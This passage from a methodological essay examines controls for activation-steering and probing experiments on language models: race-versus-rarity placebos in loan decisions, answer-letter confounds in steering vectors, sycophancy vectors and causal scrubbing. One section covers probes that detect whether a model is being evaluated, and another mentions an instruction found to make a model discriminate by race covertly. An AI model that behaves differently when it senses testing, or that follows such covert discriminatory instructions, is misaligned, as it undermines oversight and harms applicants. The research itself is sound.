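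A *confound-matched placebo* uses a separate vector for the suspected confound. With the invented approval rates, comparing rare and common White-associated names gives an 8-point gap, so most of the original 10-point gap can arise without any difference in race. The rare name has to come first in every pair, because a random order would cancel the difference. The gap in rarity should also be as large as the one between the real lists, which is difficult to achieve with names from one list. If the two lists differ by four doublings in frequency but the rare and common halves of the White-associated list differ by only two, the placebo will show about half of rarity's effect, assuming each doubling has the same effect.

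Gaddis describes a pair of names that could serve as a model for a class comparison. In New York birth records, about 92% of boys with each name, DaQuan and Jabari, had Black mothers. But 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'.

Crossing uses all four cells of the approval table:

race effect = ½[(40 − 38) + (32 − 30)] = 2 points

rarity effect = ½[(40 − 32) + (38 − 30)] = 8 points

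The same averaging works for activations. Averaging the race difference among common names with the race difference among rare names gives a vector without a consistent difference in rarity. Crossing race with rarity also reveals interactions between them. If the model approved only 20% of applicants with rare Black-associated names, having a Black-associated name would lower approval by 2 points among common names and 12 among rare ones, and the average of 7 would describe neither group. A rarity placebo that used only White-associated names would miss this interaction, because it would still show a difference of 8 points.

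If some cells have too few names, the researcher can instead fit a regression with race and the logarithm of frequency as predictors. The race estimate becomes imprecise when the two predictors are strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.8 multiplies its variance by 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8, so 30 names give about as much precision as 11 would if the predictors were uncorrelated.

### Stating race outright

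A sentence such as "the applicant is Black" doesn't share the rarity, spelling or token count of Lakisha and Jamal. If a direction built from names also separates prompts that state the applicant's race, and steers decisions on them, those three properties are poor explanations for its effect. The gender direction that An and colleagues built from word pairs partly passed such a test on first names. Pronouns would allow the same test in the loan prompts. Weinberger's account also supports this kind of test, because an effect of race should not depend on which signal the experimenter changes.

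Success would leave class as a possible explanation, since a stated race can suggest class too. Failure is even harder to interpret, because models can respond to different cues in different ways. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, including loans and visas. When the prompt stated the person's race, the model favoured people who were not white. When only a name suggested race, this effect was much smaller, and for Black-associated names it was not statistically significant.

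Changing the cue can even reverse the result. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the people in short texts. On average, the models called people with Black-associated names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White-associated names in the same biographies. They called people who introduced themselves in African American Vernacular English hireable 30.5 points less often than people who said the same thing in Standard American English. All 19 models showed both effects. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for name bias, which is easy to spot, without correcting for dialect bias.

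A hireability direction derived from names might fail to transfer to dialect even if the model represents race in both cases. Dialect also has its own confounds, such as informality, so it would need a placebo that compares formal and informal versions of the same dialect. Some judgments did agree across the two cues. For example, most of the models rated people as less self-disciplined with either cue. Since agreement can depend on the judgment, testing transfer on several questions is safer than relying on one.

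### Benchmark questions and casual messages

The same confounding affects research on evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train probes for it on benchmark questions and users' messages, which differ in format as well as context. A within-group placebo that compared one benchmark with another would not expose the problem, because both would look like benchmarks. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, from March 2026, instead varies context and format independently.

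The paper's benchmark questions come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. Its casual user messages are the openings of 1,076 ShareGPT conversations, chosen to match the benchmark questions in length. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, put suitable user messages into benchmark format by rewriting them as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The casual evaluation prompts are the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

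Two linear probes took the last-token activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as input. One was trained on the usual contrast, and the other on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each layer-24 probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
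| Casual user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe evidently responds to format. It classified almost every user message reformatted like a benchmark as an evaluation, and it missed every casual evaluation prompt. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed the probe's output, so formality isn't the cue. Results at other layers were similar. The paper concludes that the usual probes can't isolate evaluation context, but it doesn't claim that models fail to represent it.

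It also presents the second probe as having learned context independently of format. That conclusion is less secure, because the design didn't separate context from the source of the prompts. Both kinds of user message come from ShareGPT and neither kind of evaluation prompt does, so a probe that recognised typical ShareGPT topics would get the same results. This makes the perfect score on MuTual suspicious, since the opening line of an everyday dialogue rarely shows that it belongs to a test. The second probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although both collections exist to test models. A better test would use casual evaluation prompts from a source absent from the probe's training data.

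### When the placebo contains the attribute

A placebo can be too easy to pass, but it can also be too strict, because names from the same group may differ in how strongly they suggest race. When Gaddis paired first names with a typically Black surname, more than 95% of respondents perceived DaShawn as Black, but fewer than 65% perceived Bria as Black.

A placebo vector between two halves of the Black-associated list can still contain part of the race difference if some names are more strongly Black-associated than others. Suppose each name's activation contains the race difference in proportion to the strength of that association, from 0 to 1. If one half of the list averages 0.9 and the other half 0.6, the placebo vector contains 0.3 of the full difference. If the White-associated names average 0, the race vector contains 0.75, the average for the whole Black-associated list. The placebo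 then contains 40% as much of the race difference as the race vector. If the placebo flips some loan decisions, a researcher might wrongly attribute an effect of race to incidental token variation.

Placebos for class are especially prone to this problem. In Gaddis's data, the share of respondents who perceived a name as Black differed by 32 points between the sets of Black-associated names with the least and most educated mothers. The average across all Black-associated names was 74.7%, so the gap between them and the White-associated names can't exceed 75 points. A placebo that compares the two Black-associated sets would therefore differ in perceived race by at least 43% as much as the main comparison. DaQuan and Jabari may have this problem too, because names with equal shares of Black mothers don't necessarily suggest race equally strongly.

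White-associated names show the opposite relationship with education. Respondents recognised them as White 64.0% of the time when the mothers were least educated and 75.7% when they were most educated. So in both groups, a vector from higher-class to lower-class names would also point partly away from Whiteness. A race vector would therefore resemble it even if class had no effect on the loan decision.

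A placebo that contains some of the race difference is a problem only when it shows an effect. If the race vector still clearly outperforms it, the evidence against token variation is stronger than it would be with a perfect placebo. If it doesn't, the researcher can rate how strongly each name suggests race and choose pairs or splits that balance the ratings. Survey ratings are a reasonable start, but the model may have learned different associations from its training text, so it's worth also asking the model about each name in a separate prompt.

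## Does steering change the intended judgment or only the measured answer?

The controls so far mostly change the names, the labels or the vector, but measure the same outcome. In a steering experiment, that outcome is usually an answer such as "B", and a vector can make "B" more likely without changing how the model judges the applicant. A researcher can check for this by keeping the vector the same and changing how the model has to answer.

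Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, did this with NormBank, a collection of everyday behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected for a chef and taboo for an engineer. The prompt describes the situation, lists A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and asks for one letter. The researchers built difference vectors from up to 2,048 pairs of contexts, using the activation just before the answer. By that point, the model may already be preparing to write a particular letter. The vector from taboo to expected can therefore contain both the difference in judgment and the difference between preparing to write A and preparing to write C.

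### Reassigning the letters

For the test, Gao and colleagues kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed only the answer key. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector shifts the judgment from taboo to expected, it should raise A relative to B. If it only shifts the letters, it should still raise C relative to A. Write s for the log-probability of a letter and Δ for the change due to steering. Then

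meaning effect = Δ[s(A) − s(B)]

letter effect = Δ[s(C) − s(A)]

With this key, the letter effect (which the paper calls the extraction-index effect) was 3.00, and the meaning effect (the semantic-label effect) was −0.33. Both are averages over four models and three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected), after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length. Steering therefore multiplied the odds of the old target letter over the old source letter by about 20 (e^3.00), and lowered the odds of the intended label over the label it was supposed to replace by about 28%.

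A vector can produce a negative sign without working against the intended judgment, because with only three letters, any shift in the letters also shifts the labels. Suppose a vector has no effect on the judgment, raises the old target letter by 1.5, lowers the old source letter by 1.5 and leaves the third unchanged. Its meaning effect under this key would be −1.50, well below the −0.33 that Gao and colleagues measured. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other keys.

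| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect | Meaning effect if only letters mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.50 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | −1.54 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 0 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

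On average, the vectors seem to shift the judgment somewhat and the choice of answer letter much more. With the original key, both effects appear in the same number, so a researcher who used only that key would have reported 4.63 without being able to separate them.

### Letters, rows and symbols

In these prompts C was always in the third row, so the vector might have favoured the row rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six keys with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, giving 108 versions of each question. One version lists Z for normal, then X for expected, then Y for taboo. For the vector from taboo to expected, the meaning effect compares X with Y. The letter effect compares Z with X, which correspond to C and A. The row effect compares Y with Z, which are in the third and first rows.

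| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The letter effect is larger than the row effect in all four models and larger than the meaning effect in every model except Qwen. The last column of the previous table sums to zero if the original letter effect equals the others, so a pure letter preference should contribute little to the meaning effect when all six keys count equally. Qwen's meaning effect of 2.20 is therefore good evidence that its vectors shift the judgment.

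The letter effect shrank when the symbols changed. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Most of the effect is tied to the specific letters, so Gao and colleagues are right not to claim that the models represent an abstract position in a list of symbols.

A model that doesn't understand a new key might fall back on the old one. To check that the models understood the keys, the researchers asked each model nine simple questions about each key, such as which symbol means taboo, and required at least eight correct answers. Of the 72 combinations of model, key and symbols, 62 passed, and the table includes only those. The models averaged only 47% to 51% accuracy on the judgments themselves, where guessing would give 33%. But the letter effect still exceeded the meaning effect by 0.43 on pairs that a model judged correctly under all six A/B/C keys, compared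 with 0.58 overall.

### A small part of the vector

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. For many training prompts, they computed the direction in which a small push most increases the model's preference for one letter over another. Between 4 and 16 directions per model captured more than 90% of this sensitivity. They split each steering vector into a part within the space these directions span and a remainder perpendicular to it. The first part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its letter effect. The remainder kept 1.0% of the effect, and stretching it to the full vector's length made little difference.

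This is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose the directions for their influence on the letters. The remainder didn't shift the judgment either, which is more informative, so removing the letter preference did not uncover a vector for the judgment. The remainder's meaning effect, measured in probabilities, was 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector.

Vectors taken earlier in the prompt, at the end of the scenario and before the model had read the answer options, had a 98% smaller letter effect, but their meaning effect was also close to zero.

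Tripathy and Buckmann's race vector also comes from the last position before the answer. It is less likely to contain a letter preference, because Gemma nearly always gave the same letter for both names in a pair, whereas the correct letters in a NormBank pair differ by design. A researcher could still check this easily by building the race vector with A standing for approval, then steering with A standing for denial. If approvals still turn into denials, a preference for "B" can't be the reason.

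### Where the result reverses

Gao and colleagues also steered individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. In the three models where this worked at all, the letter effect again exceeded the meaning effect under all five new keys, so the pattern is not specific to difference vectors.

The same pattern also held on average for MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen was again the exception, with a larger meaning effect under every new key. It was usually the most accurate model on this task, so perhaps a vector can shift a judgment only if the model makes that judgment well. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because Gemma was also fairly accurate, at 64% to 67%, and had the strongest preference for letters.

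On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the average result reversed, and the meaning effect was larger under all five new keys. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the answer varies between tasks. However, they steered at middle layers in three of the four models on this dataset, and about three quarters of the way through the models on NormBank. When they steered halfway through the models on NormBank, the meaning effect was also larger. The choice of layer could therefore explain the reversal just as well as the choice of dataset.

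They also tried to build a better vector by averaging the vectors from all six keys, so that the letter preferences largely cancel. The new vector's meaning effect exceeded its letter effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and the gap in Mistral fell from 1.67 to 0.17. With the original key, the effect dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, so a researcher who tested only that key would have preferred the worse vector. With the labels written out as words, a format not used to build either vector, the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

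Even the better vector did not help the models tell contexts apart. On pairs such as the chef and the engineer, the models ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly with either vector than with random vectors. This is unsurprising, because adding the same vector to every activation pushes both the chef and the engineer towards "expected".

### From letters to free text

A vector can pass the letter test without detectably changing what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 models. When they swapped the letters A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their original effect. When the models answered freely, the refusal vector changed the average refusal score by only −0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18), even at double strength. The hallucination vector raised the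 hallucination score in free text by 1.60.

By contrast, the sycophancy vector produced no gain on the multiple-choice questions but raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points. Three language models scored the 918 responses, and their median scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180.

### Questions the model already answers correctly

A preference for one answer should also cause errors where that answer is wrong. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to label pairs of statements as "entailment" or "contradiction" and practically always chose "entailment". It correctly accepted that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also wrongly accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob".

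Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between activations on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Adding the vector only on contradiction questions raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. But all the questions the model had got right were entailments and nearly all those it had got wrong were contradictions, so the vector could simply favour one label. When they added it on 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

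They also compared the vector with a *logit bias*, a constant added to the score of one label just before the model chooses its answer. The two gave identical accuracy on three other reasoning tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two interventions that make a model always give the same label will have the same accuracy. The timing results are more convincing. Steering only at the final label corrected the answers to all the contradictions, while steering only during the model's written reasoning corrected none.

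The paper claims that no steering strength corrects the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but this conflicts with its own data, which show 100% accuracy on the whole dataset at three weaker settings. If those figures are right, simply pushing a model toward one label can be a real improvement. The model might distinguish the two kinds of question internally but draw the line in the wrong place, and a modest push would then correct its answers. The fall to 40.4% would mean that the push was too strong.

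*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, calls the general requirement specificity, meaning that steering should change the target property and preserve related ones. A researcher could test this in the loan experiment by asking the model whether the requested loan exceeds the applicant's income, again with A and B as the answers. If steering with the race vector also changed correct answers of "A" to "B", the loan denials would be much weaker evidence about race.

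### The same fact with two users

The sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues compared with 960 null directions was meant to make a model put the truth before agreement with the user. But a model could also score better on that test by contradicting the user more often. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. Either kind of vector should improve the model's answers when the user is wrong, but only a vector that promotes disagreement should worsen them when the user is right.

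If w and r are the changes in the correct answer's score when the user is wrong and right, a simple way to separate the two is

correction = (w + r)/2

opposition = (w − r)/2

If the changes are w = 0.3 and r = −0.3, for example, correction is 0 and opposition is 0.3. These formulas exaggerate opposition when the model already does well with correct users, because r then has little room to rise. Luo and colleagues used a more lenient rule that required w to be positive and r to be at least −0.10, allowing for uncertainty in both.

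The experiments tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scoring each model on complete answer options and on correct and incorrect continuations. Steering improved the wrong-user score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them it also lowered the correct-user score, which suggests opposition to the user. This might be because every truthful answer used to build the steering vector began with "No".

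Only Qwen with complete answer options passed both requirements. Its scores improved but its answers did not, since the number of correct answers it gave to users who were wrong went from 51 to 50 out of 64.

Three people then rated free-text responses to the same prompts. The table shows the change in the share of responses that stated the correct fact, with one-sided 99% lower bounds in parentheses.

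| Model | User is wrong | User is right | Passes both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points (4.7) | +3.1 points (−6.3) | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points (−9.4) | 0.0 points (0.0) | No |

Ratings of the free-text answers reversed the earlier results. DeepSeek had failed with both kinds of score but passed in free text, where it stated 11 more facts correctly to users who were wrong. Qwen had passed once but failed in free text. The scores were therefore a poor guide to what these models wrote.

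The human ratings cover only 64 facts, and nearly all the responses reached the 64-token limit, but the raters agreed on whether each response was true. Luo and colleagues hoped to extend the ratings with an automatic judge, but its agreement with the raters averaged an F1 score of 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required.

A researcher could also reverse the question in a loan experiment, asking in one prompt whether to approve an application and in another whether to deny it, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. A vector that only promotes "no" would reduce approvals on the first question and increase them on the second.

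### Is the model still answering the question?

All these comparisons assume that the steered model would still give one of the permitted answers if no tokens were blocked. In the loan experiment, allowing only "A" and "B" can hide cases where it wouldn't. Suppose that the probabilities before steering are 60% for "A" (approve), 38% for "B" (deny) and 2% for everything else, and that strong steering changes them to 2%, 3% and 95%. The forced answer changes from approval to denial, with "B" getting 60% of the probability left on the two permitted answers, but without the block the model would almost certainly have written something else.

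Researchers can check whether a steered model is still coherent by adding up the probabilities of "A" and "B" before blocking the other tokens. This sum showed that Llama-3.1 became incoherent under steering. Tripathy and Buckmann also plot it for Gemma in all four steering conditions, though they don't discuss the plot. Researchers should report the sum for the placebo vectors too, at each layer and strength, because the comparison is unfair if the race vector makes the model incoherent and the placebo doesn't.

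Steering can also raise measured accuracy by making more answers valid. When Yuan and Vlachos steered one DeepSeek model, its accuracy rose to between 94% and 100%. They read individual responses and found that the vector had mainly made the model give its answer in the required format. A researcher who counts unreadable answers as wrong could mistake this for better reasoning.

### Exchanging activations

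Steering at α = 40 creates activations unlike any the model computes by itself. A gentler test replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the loan decision depends on a name only through the race it suggests, replacing Emily's activation with Greg's in the same loan file should not change the decision.

The toy table from the beginning shows how to test a particular direction this way. Emily's activation is (1, 1), Lakisha's is (5, 2) and the race vector is (3, 1). Replacing only Emily's component along the race vector with Lakisha's produces (4.9, 2.3). Replacing everything except that component produces (1.1, 0.7). If only the race vector matters, the model should treat (4.9, 2.3) like Lakisha's activation and (1.1, 0.7) like Emily's.

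Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turned such exchanges into a general method in 2022. The researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute which features, and which parts don't matter for the behaviour. The algorithm then randomly exchanges activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis permits, throughout the network at once. For example, if one part is thought to check only whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activation for the list 5, 6, 7 can replace its activation for 8, 0, 4. Parts that are thought not to matter receive activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

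Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Each explanation was scored by how much of the network's performance it preserved, where 100% is the intact network and 0% is performance with randomly permuted labels. A fairly general explanation preserved 88%, and the most detailed one preserved 72%. In a two-layer language model, the researchers tested a simple account of *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The simple account preserved only 35%, and a revised version preserved 86%.

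Gemma's ordinary decisions in the loan experiment are a poor test because they hardly differed between the two groups of names. Even replacing Emily's activation with Lakisha's would rarely change a decision, so a within-group exchange would pass the control test whatever the activations encoded. Tripathy and Buckmann provide a better setting, because they also searched for instructions that would make Gemma discriminate by race without mentioning it. One was to favour applicants with a high level of "social credibility". With this instruction, Gemma approved 37.6% of new applications with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. If race explains this gap, exchanging activations within a group should preserve it, while exchanging them between groups should reverse it.

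Exchanges have the same main weakness as the placebo. If every Black-associated name is rare and every White-associated name is common, the hypotheses about race and rarity permit the same exchanges. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together. The method also requires the two inputs to match exactly on the feature, which is awkward for names that suggest race to different degrees. A wrong hypothesis can also pass, for example if it omits a part of the network that normally hurts performance, because scrambling that part removes the harm.

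The researcher also has to think of the right hypothesis, and can miss structure that is there by testing the wrong ones. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of causal abstraction analysis, a related line of work that dates back to 2020.

Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. In a later review beneath the original post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, still considered it by far the most reasonable way to measure how much an explanation accounts for. But he thought its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon that work a few months later. He suspected that others had avoided the method because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. A reply listed several uses on very small models, including one that tested an explanation of modular arithmetic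 and found that it held up well.

Another comment expressed regret for interpreting the method's numbers too confidently. It is unclear how wrong an explanation is if it keeps 72% of the performance. An experiment on names can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing how many decisions change after swapping names within a group and between groups, instead of interpreting either number alone.
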